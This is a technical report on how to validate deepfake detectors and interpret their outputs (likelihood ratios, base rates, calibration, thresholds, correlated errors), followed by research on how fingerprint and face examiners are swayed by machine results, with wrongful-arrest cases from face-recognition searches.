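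When the investigator and the detector agreed, they were right 97% of the time, but most of that reliability came from the investigator, who was right 94% of the time alone. Rettinger and colleagues recommend agreement as a signal of confidence, but it would be a weaker signal with someone worse at spotting fakes. That person would miss more of the fakes the detector also misses, so the two would agree on more wrong answers.

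All the human figures come from one person in one 105-minute session. They can't support the paper's claim that people outperform all six tools, because nobody labelled the forensic tools' 100 images by eye. Fake and genuine images also differed in size, so a program that labelled all images up to 500 pixels "fake" would have reached 60% recall and 80% specificity on the detectors' test set without analysing their content. The results for tampered photographs are harder to use, because the paper gives their number as 19 in one place and 10 in another.

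### Media from real circulation

Rettinger and colleagues took most of their material from research collections, whereas police and newsrooms receive files that have already passed through phones and social networks. An early benchmark, Deepfake-Eval-2024, contains 759 genuine and 1,191 fake images that circulated on social media in 2024. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that the best commercial detector labelled 82% of them correctly, and that three open-source models with extra training reached 61% to 69%. Since 61% of the images are fake, a program that labelled every image fake would also score about 61%.

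*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested more recent tools on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images, collected by following news events and fact-checks, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Automated searches found the candidate fakes, and human reviewers checked the evidence on each, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. No detector was used to select the images, which matters because using one would favour fakes that detectors can catch.

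On average, ten conventional detectors had a recall of 27.6% and a specificity of 88.4%. All ten did worse here than on eight other collections. The largest drop in balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, was from 92.3% to 55.9%. Six vision-language models with forensic training did slightly better, with a recall of 38.7%, but raised more false alarms. Eight general-purpose AI models did best, with an average recall of 51.9% and a specificity of 94.4%. The best of these was Gemini-3.8-Flash, with a recall of 60.0% and a specificity of 98.4%.

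That lead may not hold for the car-park video. General-purpose models can use information about public events. One rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames partly because the sign had survived that fire, but no such information exists about a quarrel between neighbours. The models also used captions and watermarks. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 of the fakes to remove the surrounding post, the general-purpose models' recall fell by 12.8 percentage points, while the conventional detectors' rose by 5. A laboratory therefore has to decide whether to submit whole screenshots or cropped pictures, and validate the tool on the same kind of file.

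Small edits were harder still. In one case, somebody removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. In 17 of 20 such pairs, most systems accepted both pictures. A video in which somebody has changed only the neighbour's mouth could pose a similar problem.

The collection includes only fakes that somebody has exposed and documented, and its genuine photographs come from sources with photographer credits, editorial records or archives. False-alarm rates measured on it may therefore be lower than the rates for dark, compressed phone footage.

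### From a label to a probability

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the item is fake than if it is genuine. For a "fake" label, it equals recall divided by the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity). FaceOnLive labelled 70% of fakes and 8% of genuine images "fake", so its likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.08 = 8.75. A ratio of 1 would mean the label carried no information.

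The chance that the item is fake also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the items submitted. Suppose police submit 1,000 images, of which 100 are fake. FaceOnLive labels 70 of the fakes "fake", along with 72 of the 900 genuine images. Of the 142 images with that label, 49% are fake. The general rule uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

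odds after the label = odds before the label × likelihood ratio

At a base rate of 10%, the odds before the label are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 8.75 gives 0.97 to 1, or 49% again.

| Base rate | Chance the item is fake after a "fake" label | Chance the item is fake after a "real" label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 25% |
| 10% | 49% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.3% |

The same output can therefore be strong evidence in a unit that receives only disputed videos and a probable false alarm in one that screens everything. Vendors often advertise precision, the share of "fake" labels that are correct, which depends on the base rate. FaceOnLive's precision was 93% in the test by Rettinger and colleagues, where 60% of the images were fake. With the same recall and specificity, it would be 49% for the police above.

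Police rarely know their base rate. A laboratory can estimate it from old cases in which a confession or the original file showed whether the item was fake, though such cases may not be typical. It is safer to repeat the calculation with low, middle and high values and see whether the decision changes. Other evidence also shifts the starting odds for a particular item. If phone records put the neighbour in another town that evening, the odds that the video is fake were high before anyone ran a detector.

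The likelihood ratio of 8.75 is uncertain because FaceOnLive's specificity comes from only 60 genuine images, 55 of which it labelled correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that specificity runs from about 82% to 96%, so with recall held at 0.70, the ratio could be from about 4 to 19. Ten times as many genuine images with the same error rate would narrow the range to roughly 6.5 to 11. False alarms deserve most of the testing effort because a small change in a small false-alarm rate greatly changes the ratio.

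A likelihood ratio is also a fairer way to compare tools than recall. In the test by Yu and colleagues, the forensic model FakeVLM had the highest recall (66.5%) but also flagged nearly half the genuine photographs, so its "fake" label has a ratio of only 1.3. The ratio is 2.4 when calculated from the average rates of the ten conventional detectors, and 38 for Gemini, though Gemini's figure depends on just ten false alarms.

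A tool that accepts only still images has to test a video frame by frame, which changes the error rate. Suppose the examiner exports 20 frames from the car-park video and treats the video as fake if FaceOnLive flags any of them. If errors on the frames were independent, a genuine video would fail this test 81% of the time (1 − 0.92²⁰). Frames from one video resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but the published specificity for single images no longer applies. The laboratory would have to validate the whole procedure, including the number of frames and the rule for combining their results.

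### A "real" label and an unfamiliar generator

For a "real" label, the likelihood ratio is the share of fakes that the tool misses divided by its specificity. FaceOnLive's ratio is 0.30 / 0.92 = 0.33, so the label cuts the odds of a fake to a third of what they were before. That figure is an average over all the generators in the test.

If the tool never catches a particular generator, it labels all of that generator's output "real", and the ratio becomes 1 / 0.92 = 1.09. An examiner who thought there was a 50% chance that an image came from HeyGen would put it at 52% after FaceOnLive returned "real". The label barely changes the estimate, and it slightly raises the probability of a fake because the tool sometimes flags genuine images but never flags these fakes.

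The average also depends on the mix of generators in the test. HeyGen supplied one in nine of the fakes. If it supplied half the fakes that reach a police unit, and FaceOnLive's other rates stayed the same, overall recall would fall from 70% to 39%. At a base rate of 50%, the chance that an item labelled "real" was fake would rise from 25% to 40%.

Police usually don't know which program would have made a suspected fake, and new programs appear all the time. A "real" label on the car-park video therefore means at most that the detector found none of the traces it can recognise.

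### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90% probability

A classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes that score towards 1 for the fakes in the training set and towards 0 for the genuine items. This does not ensure that nine out of ten new items with a score of 0.9 will be fake, especially when they come from cameras or generators not represented in the training set.

The scores that Rettinger and colleagues recorded were a poor guide to when the detectors were wrong. DecopyAI gave an average score of 88% to the fakes it caught and 94% to the genuine images it wrongly flagged, although there were only four of those. FaceOnLive's false alarms scored lower than its correct detections, at 76% against 95%, so a very high score from FaceOnLive might be slightly stronger evidence of a fake. The fakes that DecopyAI missed averaged 4%, close to the 3% average for the genuine images it labelled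 correctly, and its scores for the HeyGen fakes averaged 0.05%. An investigator who took these scores as probabilities would have been almost certain that the HeyGen images were authentic.

Calibration uses test results to convert a detector's raw score into a probability. The laboratory runs the detector on files of known origin, groups them by score and counts the fakes in each group. If 60 of the 100 files that score around 0.9 are fake, the laboratory treats a score of 0.9 as a 60% probability that a file is fake. If there are too few files to fill the groups, it can fit a smooth curve through the results, for example by logistic regression.

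A calibrated probability depends on the base rate of fakes in the files used to calibrate it. Suppose a detector that was perfectly calibrated on a half-fake collection outputs "fake, 87%". The odds are 0.87 / 0.13, or 6.7, and because the collection started at even odds, 6.7 is also the likelihood ratio. Where 10% of submissions are fake, the same output means a probability of 43%. A laboratory needs to know the share of fakes in the calibration set to make this correction, so it cannot do so if the vendor discloses nothing about its data.

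Calibration also cannot correct for a kind of fake that a detector misses, because it assigns the same probability to every file with the same score. DecopyAI, for example, scored the HeyGen fakes lower, on average, than genuine photographs.

### Choosing a threshold

To turn a score into a label, someone has to choose a threshold, often 0.5. Lowering it catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items, and raising it does the opposite. Moving the threshold does not make the detector better at telling fakes from genuine items. The area under the curve (AUC) measures that ability. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

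A detector can rank images well and still perform badly at a given threshold. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) ran 36 tools on 100 images chosen for difficulty, 79 fake and 21 genuine. The commercial detectors Hive and TruthScan had AUCs of 0.90 and 0.92, but at a threshold of 0.5 they caught only 30% and 35% of the fakes. Neither flagged any genuine image. A lower threshold would probably have caught many more fakes but also raised some false alarms. The researchers used 0.5 as a common threshold across tools. TruthScan also returns its own category, and a customer who relies on that might see different results.

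A specificity of 100% would make the likelihood ratio of a "fake" label infinite, but 21 genuine images are too few to support that conclusion. A detector with an actual false-alarm rate of 13% would have about a 5% chance of labelling all 21 correctly. With a 13% false-alarm rate, TruthScan's likelihood ratio would be only 2.7.

The test also shows why a purchaser should ignore accuracy figures reported without recall and specificity. One open-source detector caught every fake but accepted only 2 of the 21 genuine images. Its accuracy was still 81%, and a program that always answered "fake" would have scored 79%.

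The right threshold depends on how the verdict will be used. If a "fake" label only moves a video up an examiner's queue, the force can set the threshold low and accept false alarms. If the label might lead an investigator to doubt the woman's account, the threshold should be high enough to make false alarms rare, even though the detector will miss more fakes. In either case, the laboratory should choose the threshold on one set of files and measure the error rates on another, because the error rates will look lower on the files used to choose the threshold than on new ones.

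Sometimes no threshold is good enough. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events* (2026) tested seven detectors on AI-generated videos of crises. At thresholds that falsely flagged 5% of genuine videos, the detectors on average caught 6.0% to 7.5% of the fakes from open-source generators and 2.8% to 6.4% of those from closed commercial ones. Flagging 5% of videos at random would catch 5% of the fakes. A "fake" label here has a likelihood ratio of about 0.6 to 1.5, so it would be nearly worthless as evidence.

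### Several detectors are not several witnesses

Running more detectors adds little if they miss the same fakes. FaceOnLive, Bitmind and DecopyAI all returned "real" for every HeyGen image, so for those fakes the second and third labels added nothing to the first. If the three detectors' errors were independent, their likelihood ratios could be multiplied. Using the rates in the first table, three "real" labels would then have a combined ratio of 0.33 × 0.52 × 0.56, or about 0.10, and would reduce a 50% chance of a fake to 9%.

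In Yu and colleagues' results, all ten conventional detectors missed the same image 94 times out of 600. Their individual recall figures imply that this would have happened only about 23 times if they had missed fakes independently. Similar training data is one likely cause, since detectors that learn from the same generators can learn the same traces and miss the same ones. Some fakes are also harder to detect than others, whatever the training. Whichever cause dominates, ten "real" labels are worth much less than ten independent opinions.

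In the extreme case, two products run the same model under different names, so the second result just repeats the first. This is hard to rule out when vendors keep their design and training data secret.

Tools that use different kinds of evidence are less likely to miss the same fakes. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that every conventional detector missed, and the conventional detector B-Free caught 79 of the 240 that Gemini missed. Treating an image as fake when either of these two flagged it would raise recall from Gemini's 60% to 73%. But Gemini flagged 1.6% of genuine photographs and B-Free 3.1%, so the pair would flag between 3.1% and 4.7%. The likelihood ratio of a "fake" result would fall from 38 for Gemini alone to somewhere between 16 and 23, while a "real" result would become more informative. Whether the pair is an improvement depends on whether missed fakes or false alarms matter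 more.

The laboratory can avoid assuming that the detectors are independent by validating the combination as a single tool. It runs all the detectors on the same known files and counts how often each pattern of results, such as two "fake" labels and one "real", occurs among the fakes and among the genuine items. The same approach works when a person and a machine are paired, although arranging the review then raises further problems.

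### Leaving some items without a verdict

A detector with a single threshold labels every item, even those that score close to it. A laboratory can instead set two thresholds and have the detector abstain on scores between them. Suppose the laboratory validates a detector on 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine videos. It sets the upper threshold so that only 10 genuine videos score above it, and finds that 400 fakes also score above it. It sets the lower threshold so that only 50 fakes score below it, and finds that 600 genuine videos also score below it.

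| Score | Fakes | Genuine videos | Likelihood ratio | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the upper limit | 400 | 10 | 40 | "Fake" |
| Between the limits | 550 | 390 | 1.4 | No verdict |
| Below the lower limit | 50 | 600 | 0.08 | "Real" |

Items in the band have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the laboratory loses little evidence by withholding a label. But this reduces coverage, the share of items that get a verdict, to 53% in this example. Deshmukh and colleagues report coverage separately and leave refusals out of the other measures. A purchaser needs coverage as well as those measures, because a tool can look accurate by refusing every difficult item.

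The laboratory can also work backwards from the certainty it wants. If a "fake" verdict is to mean a 95% probability at a base rate of 10%, the odds must rise from 1 to 9 to 19 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 171. A detector that scores 40% of fakes above the upper limit would then need a false-alarm rate of no more than 0.23%. To show that with 95% confidence, the laboratory would have to test about 1,300 genuine videos without a single false alarm. If it can't run a test that large, it should make a weaker claim and word its conclusions accordingly.

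Withholding a verdict on middle scores works only if doubtful items score in the middle. Of the 150 images that Rettinger and colleagues submitted, DecopyAI gave only 17 a score between 20% and 80%, and FaceOnLive only 14. The HeyGen fakes mostly scored far below that range, so withholding a verdict there would not have prevented the false "real" labels. A laboratory that worries about unfamiliar generators can let the detector return only "fake" or no verdict. It still has to screen out items outside the range the detector was tested on before running it.

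Disagreement among detectors can be another reason to abstain. Maura Grossman, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, co-directs a Canadian team building a free, open-source tool to help courts tell real evidence from fake. In October 2026, Global News' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* reported that the tool combines several algorithms, which vote on whether an item is AI-generated. Grossman had tried it in two real situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be helpful.

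Two attempts are too few to measure the tool's performance. Giving no verdict is better than giving a wrong one, but it offers little help to a court that has to rule on the evidence anyway. A consensus among detectors would not have settled the matter either, since three detectors agreed on the wrong label for all ten HeyGen images.

Grossman says part of the difficulty is that files can be altered or lost before they reach court. Social networks compress images and usually strip their metadata, emailing them changes the data again, and the original may be gone by the time of a lawsuit three years later. She told Global News that the team never saw its tool as a complete solution and that someone would still have to testify about the reasons for a conclusion. The team plans to consult police and policymakers next, and Grossman now expects the answer to involve law, regulation and public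 education as well as software.

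## How fingerprint and face examiners are swayed by machine results

Fingerprint examiners used search software long before deepfake detectors existed, and researchers have studied how its output affects them during real casework. Unlike a detector, which labels one item, a fingerprint or face search returns several candidates, and someone then decides which, if any, is the right person.

### The candidate list

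Suppose the woman in the car-park case had not recognised the man who threatened her. Police could lift a fingerprint from her car door and run it through an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS). The system extracts the print's features, scores them against the stored prints of known people and lists the highest-scoring prints in order. An examiner then compares each candidate with the print from the door and records an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result.

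Police could also search a video frame that shows the man's face. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) explains that facial recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, typically 128 to 512, and measures how similar two lists are. In a search, the program ranks everyone in the database by their similarity to the face in the frame. At a passport gate, it compares only two faces and reports "same" or "different" depending on whether their similarity reaches a threshold.

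A search can return candidates even if the right person is not in the database, and a larger database contains more lookalikes. If one person in a million resembles the person sought closely enough to fool a careful reviewer, a database of 3,000 people probably contains no such lookalike, but a database of 30 million contains about 30. The FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings after a search of a large fingerprint database found that his print was very similar to one from the investigation.

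Swofford and Champod allow such searches even at Level 0 because the examiner still compares the prints. That reason holds only if the order of the list does not affect the comparison.

### Where the true match appears in a fingerprint list

*Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) tested this assumption with 23 examiners of latent prints, the prints people leave at a scene. The researchers mixed 3,680 candidate lists, requiring 55,200 comparisons, into the examiners' normal casework. All the examiners were qualified to testify in court, and none knew that the lists were part of an experiment.

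Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, used 160 latent prints of medium or low quality. They prepared five candidate lists for each print, with the true match at the top, near the top, near the bottom, at the bottom or absent. Each examiner received one of the five lists for each print. Because different examiners saw the same pair of prints at different positions, the researchers could separate the effect of position from the difficulty of the comparison. Half the lists had 10 candidates and half had 20. The examiners had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, even after finding a match.

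Examiners spent more time on the true match when it was first in the list than when the same print was lower down. This was true even when the print was last, although the recorded times for that position were too long because they included the clicks needed to submit the list.

Examiners missed the true match in 502 of the 1,832 comparisons that included it, or 27.4%. In slightly more than half of these cases they excluded the right person, and in the rest they recorded an inconclusive result. The match's position alone made no clear difference to the miss rate, which was 26.2% with the match at the top and 26.3% at the bottom. The higher rates in between (28.3% and 31.3%) could have arisen by chance.

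Dror and Wertheim found an effect of position on misses only after taking comparison time into account. The abstract of the 2012 article reports the effect without this qualification. Shorter comparison times were associated with more misses, and the increase was steeper when the match was below the top position. If their model uses natural logarithms, as is usual, halving the time was associated with odds of a miss about 1.5 times as high for a match lower in the list, but only 1.2 times as high for a match at the top. As they acknowledge, this is a correlation. Examiners may have given up quickly on the least clear prints and might have missed those matches however long they looked.

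The examiners made only 49 false matches, about one in every 1,100 comparisons, and these clustered on the first and second candidates. In 37 of the 49 cases, the examiner had reported more than one match in the same list. Since a list could contain at most one true match, those reports may have been clicking errors. The other 12 false matches, about one in every 300 lists, also clustered near the top of the list.

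This clustering does not prove that rank caused the errors, because search software puts the most similar prints first, and similar prints are the easiest to confuse. Dror and Wertheim reply that some false matches occurred in lists where the true match was lower down, so the examiner had passed over a more similar print. But the wrongly chosen print may still have been the most similar of the non-matching ones. The evidence is also weak, because all four such errors in the 20-candidate lists were among those the researchers set aside as possible wrong clicks, and the remaining pattern in the 10-candidate lists was not statistically significant.

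In two further experiments, Dror and Wertheim changed the scores beside the candidates. Spreading the scores further apart had no overall effect on how often examiners missed matches, although in the third experiment examiners tended to spend longer on candidates with higher scores. In the second experiment, Dror and Wertheim also shuffled some lists, and examiners missed more matches in those. But shuffling also roughly halved the true match's average score, so either the shuffling or the lower scores could be responsible, and the increase did not recur in the third experiment. On this evidence, rank affects examiners more than scores do.

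Because the examiners believed they were doing ordinary work, these results are better evidence about casework than a laboratory exercise would be, but they do not give casework error rates. The database held the prints of just over 3,000 people. A search of tens of millions would return closer lookalikes, so false matches could be more common. About half the lists contained the true match, while most real searches find none. Some laboratories also let examiners stop at the first identification, so an examiner who made a false match at the top of the list would never reach the true match further down.

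An examiner can have good reason to pay more attention to the first candidate. Dror and Wertheim note that most successful searches put the true match first, so the ranking contains useful information, and they considered it premature to recommend hiding the ranking. But the examiner then reports the conclusion as an independent judgement of the prints, even though the software's ranking may have influenced it.

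### A label beside two faces

Much of the evidence on faces comes from volunteers without forensic training. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 such volunteers a paper questionnaire with 12 pairs of unfamiliar faces. The volunteers rated each pair from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person). One group saw only the faces. Two other groups also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer in one group and to a person in the second. Each pair was labelled "same person" for about half of these volunteers and "different people" for the rest, so the labels were right only about half the time, no better than chance.

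The labels still changed the answers. Volunteers accepted 72% of the true matches labelled "same person" and 66% of those labelled "different people". For pairs of two different people, the rates were 25% and 17%. The average rating differed by 0.39 points between the two labels. Howard and colleagues also describe an effect of a full step on the scale, but only in the middle of the scale, where a label could move someone from "not sure" to "somewhat certain".

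Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, distinguishes two ways the labels could have affected volunteers' answers. The labels could have distracted volunteers from the faces, making them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, or changed how much similarity they required before answering "same". Howard and colleagues found clear evidence only of the second. The volunteers seem to have examined the faces as well as before, but they accepted weaker resemblance when the label read "same person".

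This matters when police treat a reviewer's agreement as a second piece of evidence. Without a label, volunteers answered "same" for 70% of matching pairs and 19% of non-matching pairs, so a "same" answer had a likelihood ratio of 3.7. After a "same person" label, the figures were 72% and 25%, and the ratio fell to 2.9. An officer who counted the software's match and the reviewer's agreement as independent would overestimate their combined weight.

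Labels supposedly from a computer had almost the same effect as labels supposedly from a person, although more volunteers distrusted other people (18%) than computers (8%). The influence may therefore have little to do with computers, and a colleague's opinion could have the same effect.

Random labels can show that a label influences judgement, because nothing else differs between the conditions, but they are less useful for predicting what a trained examiner would do. Most volunteers finished within 15 minutes, while a forensic examiner may spend weeks on one comparison, and real software is right far more than half the time.

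### Volunteers with a system that is usually right

Carragher and Hancock gave volunteers a more realistic system. Across five experiments, 608 people in the United Kingdom judged 84 pairs of faces without help and then another 84. For the second set, everyone except those in a control group saw answers from a simulated face recognition system. A real program had judged all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers added errors to the simulated system's answers. In most of the experiments, these errors were on the pairs that had been hardest for the program. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

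| Simulated system | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | 97.6 | 75.5 | 83.5 |
| High accuracy, with a similarity score | 97.6 | 76.2 | 86.6 |
| Slightly lower accuracy | 92.9 | 76.6 | 84.0 |
| Slightly lower accuracy, figure not disclosed | 92.9 | 74.3 | 81.2 |
| Errors on pairs that people find easy | 90.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Errors on pairs that people find hard | 90.5 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
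| Low accuracy | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 |
| Low accuracy, figure not disclosed | 54.8 | 76.0 | 75.0 |

Every system with more than 90% accuracy helped the volunteers, but they always did worse with it than the system did alone. Most of the loss came from under-reliance. In the first experiment, the system was right on 82 of the 84 pairs, while the average volunteer using it was right on about 70. That volunteer must have overruled about 12 to 14 of the system's correct answers, depending on how many of its two errors they corrected. The rate of under-reliance was therefore between 14% and 17%, even though the researchers had told the volunteers exactly how accurate the system was.

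The volunteers also failed to correct many of the system's errors. The clearest evidence comes from the experiment in which the system gave wrong answers on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Accuracy on those pairs fell when the system's answer was wrong, although Carragher and Hancock had expected volunteers to catch these obvious mistakes and so outperform the system. Accuracy fell further on hard pairs, where people had less reason to be confident in their own judgement.

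The same faces also tend to be difficult for both people and software. Carragher and Hancock found that when the real program rated two pictures of the same person as less alike, people also found the pair harder. Pictures of two different people tended to be harder for people when the program rated them as more alike, but this relationship was weaker. A reviewer is therefore likely to do worst on many of the pairs that the software gets wrong, just as several detectors tend to miss the same fakes.

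A system that was right only 54.8% of the time left the volunteers' accuracy almost unchanged, even when nobody had told them how poor it was, so they were not just following whatever answer they saw. They may have worked out that the system was unreliable from mistakes they could see. That would be harder in casework, where a reviewer may never learn which answers were wrong.

A 2024 follow-up looked at trust among 160 volunteers in the United States who used a simulated system with 95% accuracy. They scored 82.2% alone and 91.3% with the system, again below the system's own score. The 130 who said they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not. On the two pairs that the system got wrong, however, those who trusted it averaged 1.06 correct answers, compared with 1.33 for those who did not. Both groups had averaged about 1.6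 on similar pairs without the system.

Greater trust therefore raised overall accuracy, because the system was usually right, but it also made volunteers worse at catching errors, which is the main purpose of a human check. Fifteen of the 160 volunteers matched every pair correctly with the system's help, so such a partnership can work. These high scorers tended to be good at matching faces already, which suggests that selecting reviewers by ability might help more than encouraging everyone to trust or distrust the software.

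None of these experiments tested forensic face examiners, so the rates don't apply directly to them. People whose jobs involve checking faces aren't necessarily good at it, either. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, with individual scores from 57% to 95%.

### Choosing from a list of faces

A list is harder to judge than a single pair because the software selects several people who resemble the target. Carragher and Hancock describe an experiment by White and colleagues (2015), who used a commercial system to select the eight closest faces from a database of millions. Participants picked the right person only 45% of the time when that person was in the list, and correctly rejected all eight faces only 45% of the time when the person was absent. Students made errors on more than half the lists, as did passport officers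 who used such software every day. In another experiment, Heyer and colleagues (2018) found that novices and professional face reviewers made more errors as the list grew longer.

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, examined what happens when the list also contains scores or background information. They gave 149 US volunteers two simulated searches each. Each search showed an image of a suspect from a real surveillance camera beside three candidates. The researchers had chosen candidates who resembled the suspect, but none was meant to be the right person.

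In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Volunteers rated the face with the score of 98 as most similar to the suspect, at an average of 4.21 on a seven-point scale, against 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. But the scores did not affect whom they identified. Of the 110 volunteers who picked someone, about a third chose each candidate.

In the other search, random background information replaced the scores. One candidate supposedly had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the military. Among the 84 volunteers who picked someone, 51% chose the man with the convictions, 23% the man with military service, and 26% the man who had been in prison, even though he could not have been there according to the information they were given.

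Three features of the study make the effects of scores and background information harder to compare. All the faces in the first search were white and all those in the second were Black, while 69% of the volunteers were white, and people generally find faces of another race harder to tell apart. The candidate with the highest score always appeared first, so the higher similarity ratings may partly reflect position. Only 21 of the 149 volunteers made fewer than two errors when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true, which suggests that many had paid little attention.

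The experiment does show that untrained people readily choose somebody, even when they can answer "none of them". About 74% identified an innocent man in the first search and 57% in the second. A police reviewer might be more cautious, since some research suggests that professional face examiners are less willing than novices to declare a match. But many of the people who run face searches are not examiners. A 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, cited by Stewart and Kukucka, found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. The volunteers' results may therefore apply better to investigators than to trained examiners.

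### From a lead to an arrest

Police policies often describe a face search result as a lead, which means officers must find other evidence before they arrest anyone. The case of Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom deputies arrested in August 2024, shows how that safeguard can fail. The account below relies largely on his June 2026 lawsuit, whose allegations no court has yet tested.

In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the officer who responded watched the security footage but photographed the screen with his phone instead of taking a copy. An investigator later used these low-resolution pictures, which showed a face partly in shadow and turned away from the camera, for the face search.

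The search used the Pinellas County sheriff's system, which has held tens of millions of booking and driver's licence photographs. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that the complaint describes the output as a list of possible matches that included Dillon. The police report called it a match to Dillon with 93% confidence. Like a detector's score, a similarity score of 93 is not a 93% probability, and with so many photographs to search, the software could easily have found a stranger who looked like the suspect.

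The police had several ways to check the result without relying on anyone's judgement of a face. The suspect was collecting food that someone had ordered in advance, so the restaurant might have had an account name and payment details. The manager recognised the suspect as a regular customer, which Dillon was unlikely to be because he lived more than 300 miles away. Footage of earlier visits might have shown the suspect's face more clearly. Investigators could also have sought a warrant for Dillon's phone location data. The complaint alleges that they did none of this.

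The police did search records from automatic number-plate readers, which showed none of Dillon's vehicles in Jacksonville Beach within 48 hours of the incident. He could have travelled in another car, so the result did not clear him, but it gave them a reason to keep investigating. The complaint alleges that the lead investigator left important evidence in Dillon's favour out of the arrest warrant application.

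The police also showed a witness a set of photographs, and the witness picked Dillon, but the search had already compromised this as independent evidence. Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error* sets out the complaint's reasoning. Police normally place a suspect's photograph among fillers, which are pictures of other people who broadly resemble the culprit. Software had selected Dillon from a huge database because his face looked like the one in the footage, so he probably resembled the culprit more closely than the fillers did. A witness who picked the closest face would pick him even though he was innocent.

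When a face search has produced the suspect, a witness who picks that suspect from a lineup adds little evidence, because the software and the witness are responding to the same resemblance. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time, and an innocent suspect who looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do 10% of the time. A pick then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the search has produced an innocent lookalike whom witnesses pick 40% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.5.

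Dillon spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months later, after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work on the day of the incident.

In a more recent case, the lead also passed between police forces. Angela Lipps of Tennessee was arrested in July 2025 on charges of bank theft in North Dakota and spent six months in jail. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was minding four young children. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, her complaint alleges that a Fargo detective used a face search result to seek the warrant without corroborating it. She says she had never been to North Dakota and no transaction, record or bank witness connected her to the thefts.

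Police in neighbouring West Fargo held the licence for the search software. Their policy, like the state's, prohibits officers from relying on such results alone, but if the allegations are right, it did not stop a detective in another force from doing so. A force that runs searches for others could attach the restriction to each result, but this would work only if the officer receiving the result followed it.

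Common Dreams reports that Dillon is one of at least 15 people in the United States whom police have wrongfully arrested after incorrect face search results. This count does not give an error rate, because it omits wrongful arrests that never became public and the total number of arrests that followed face searches is missing. The known cases are more useful for showing which checks can fail.

A federal court in Kentucky has since treated corroboration as a constitutional requirement. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank. He alleges that the detective relied solely on a face match, although the department's policy treated such matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November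 2026 the judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that qualified immunity, which often protects officials from being sued personally, did not shield the detective at this stage.

The ruling does not establish that Osorio's allegations are true, and other courts do not have to follow it. It may also leave cases like Dillon's unresolved, because the police in his case could point to a witness who had picked him. Requiring corroboration protects an innocent person only if the second piece of evidence does not depend on the same resemblance as the first. Payment records or phone location data would meet that condition, but a witness's choice from photographs that include the software's candidate would not.

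## How people use a deepfake detector's advice

Researchers have also tested how people respond to a deepfake detector's verdict by showing them videos, images or articles of known origin along with the verdict. Most participants were volunteers or students.

### Fifty videos and a prize-winning model

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the first large experiment of this kind. The experiment used the model that won the Deepfake Detection Challenge and 50 ten-second videos of unknown actors, half of them deepfakes. Participants watched a video and moved a slider to show how confident they were that it was real or fake. They then saw the model's estimate of the probability that it was fake and could move the slider again. Of the 9,492 participants, 304 were paid participants recruited through Prolific, and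 the rest found the experiment online.

The paid participants were right 66% of the time on their own and 73% of the time after seeing the model's prediction. The model was right on 40 of the 50 videos (80%), so the average participant would have done better by always copying it.

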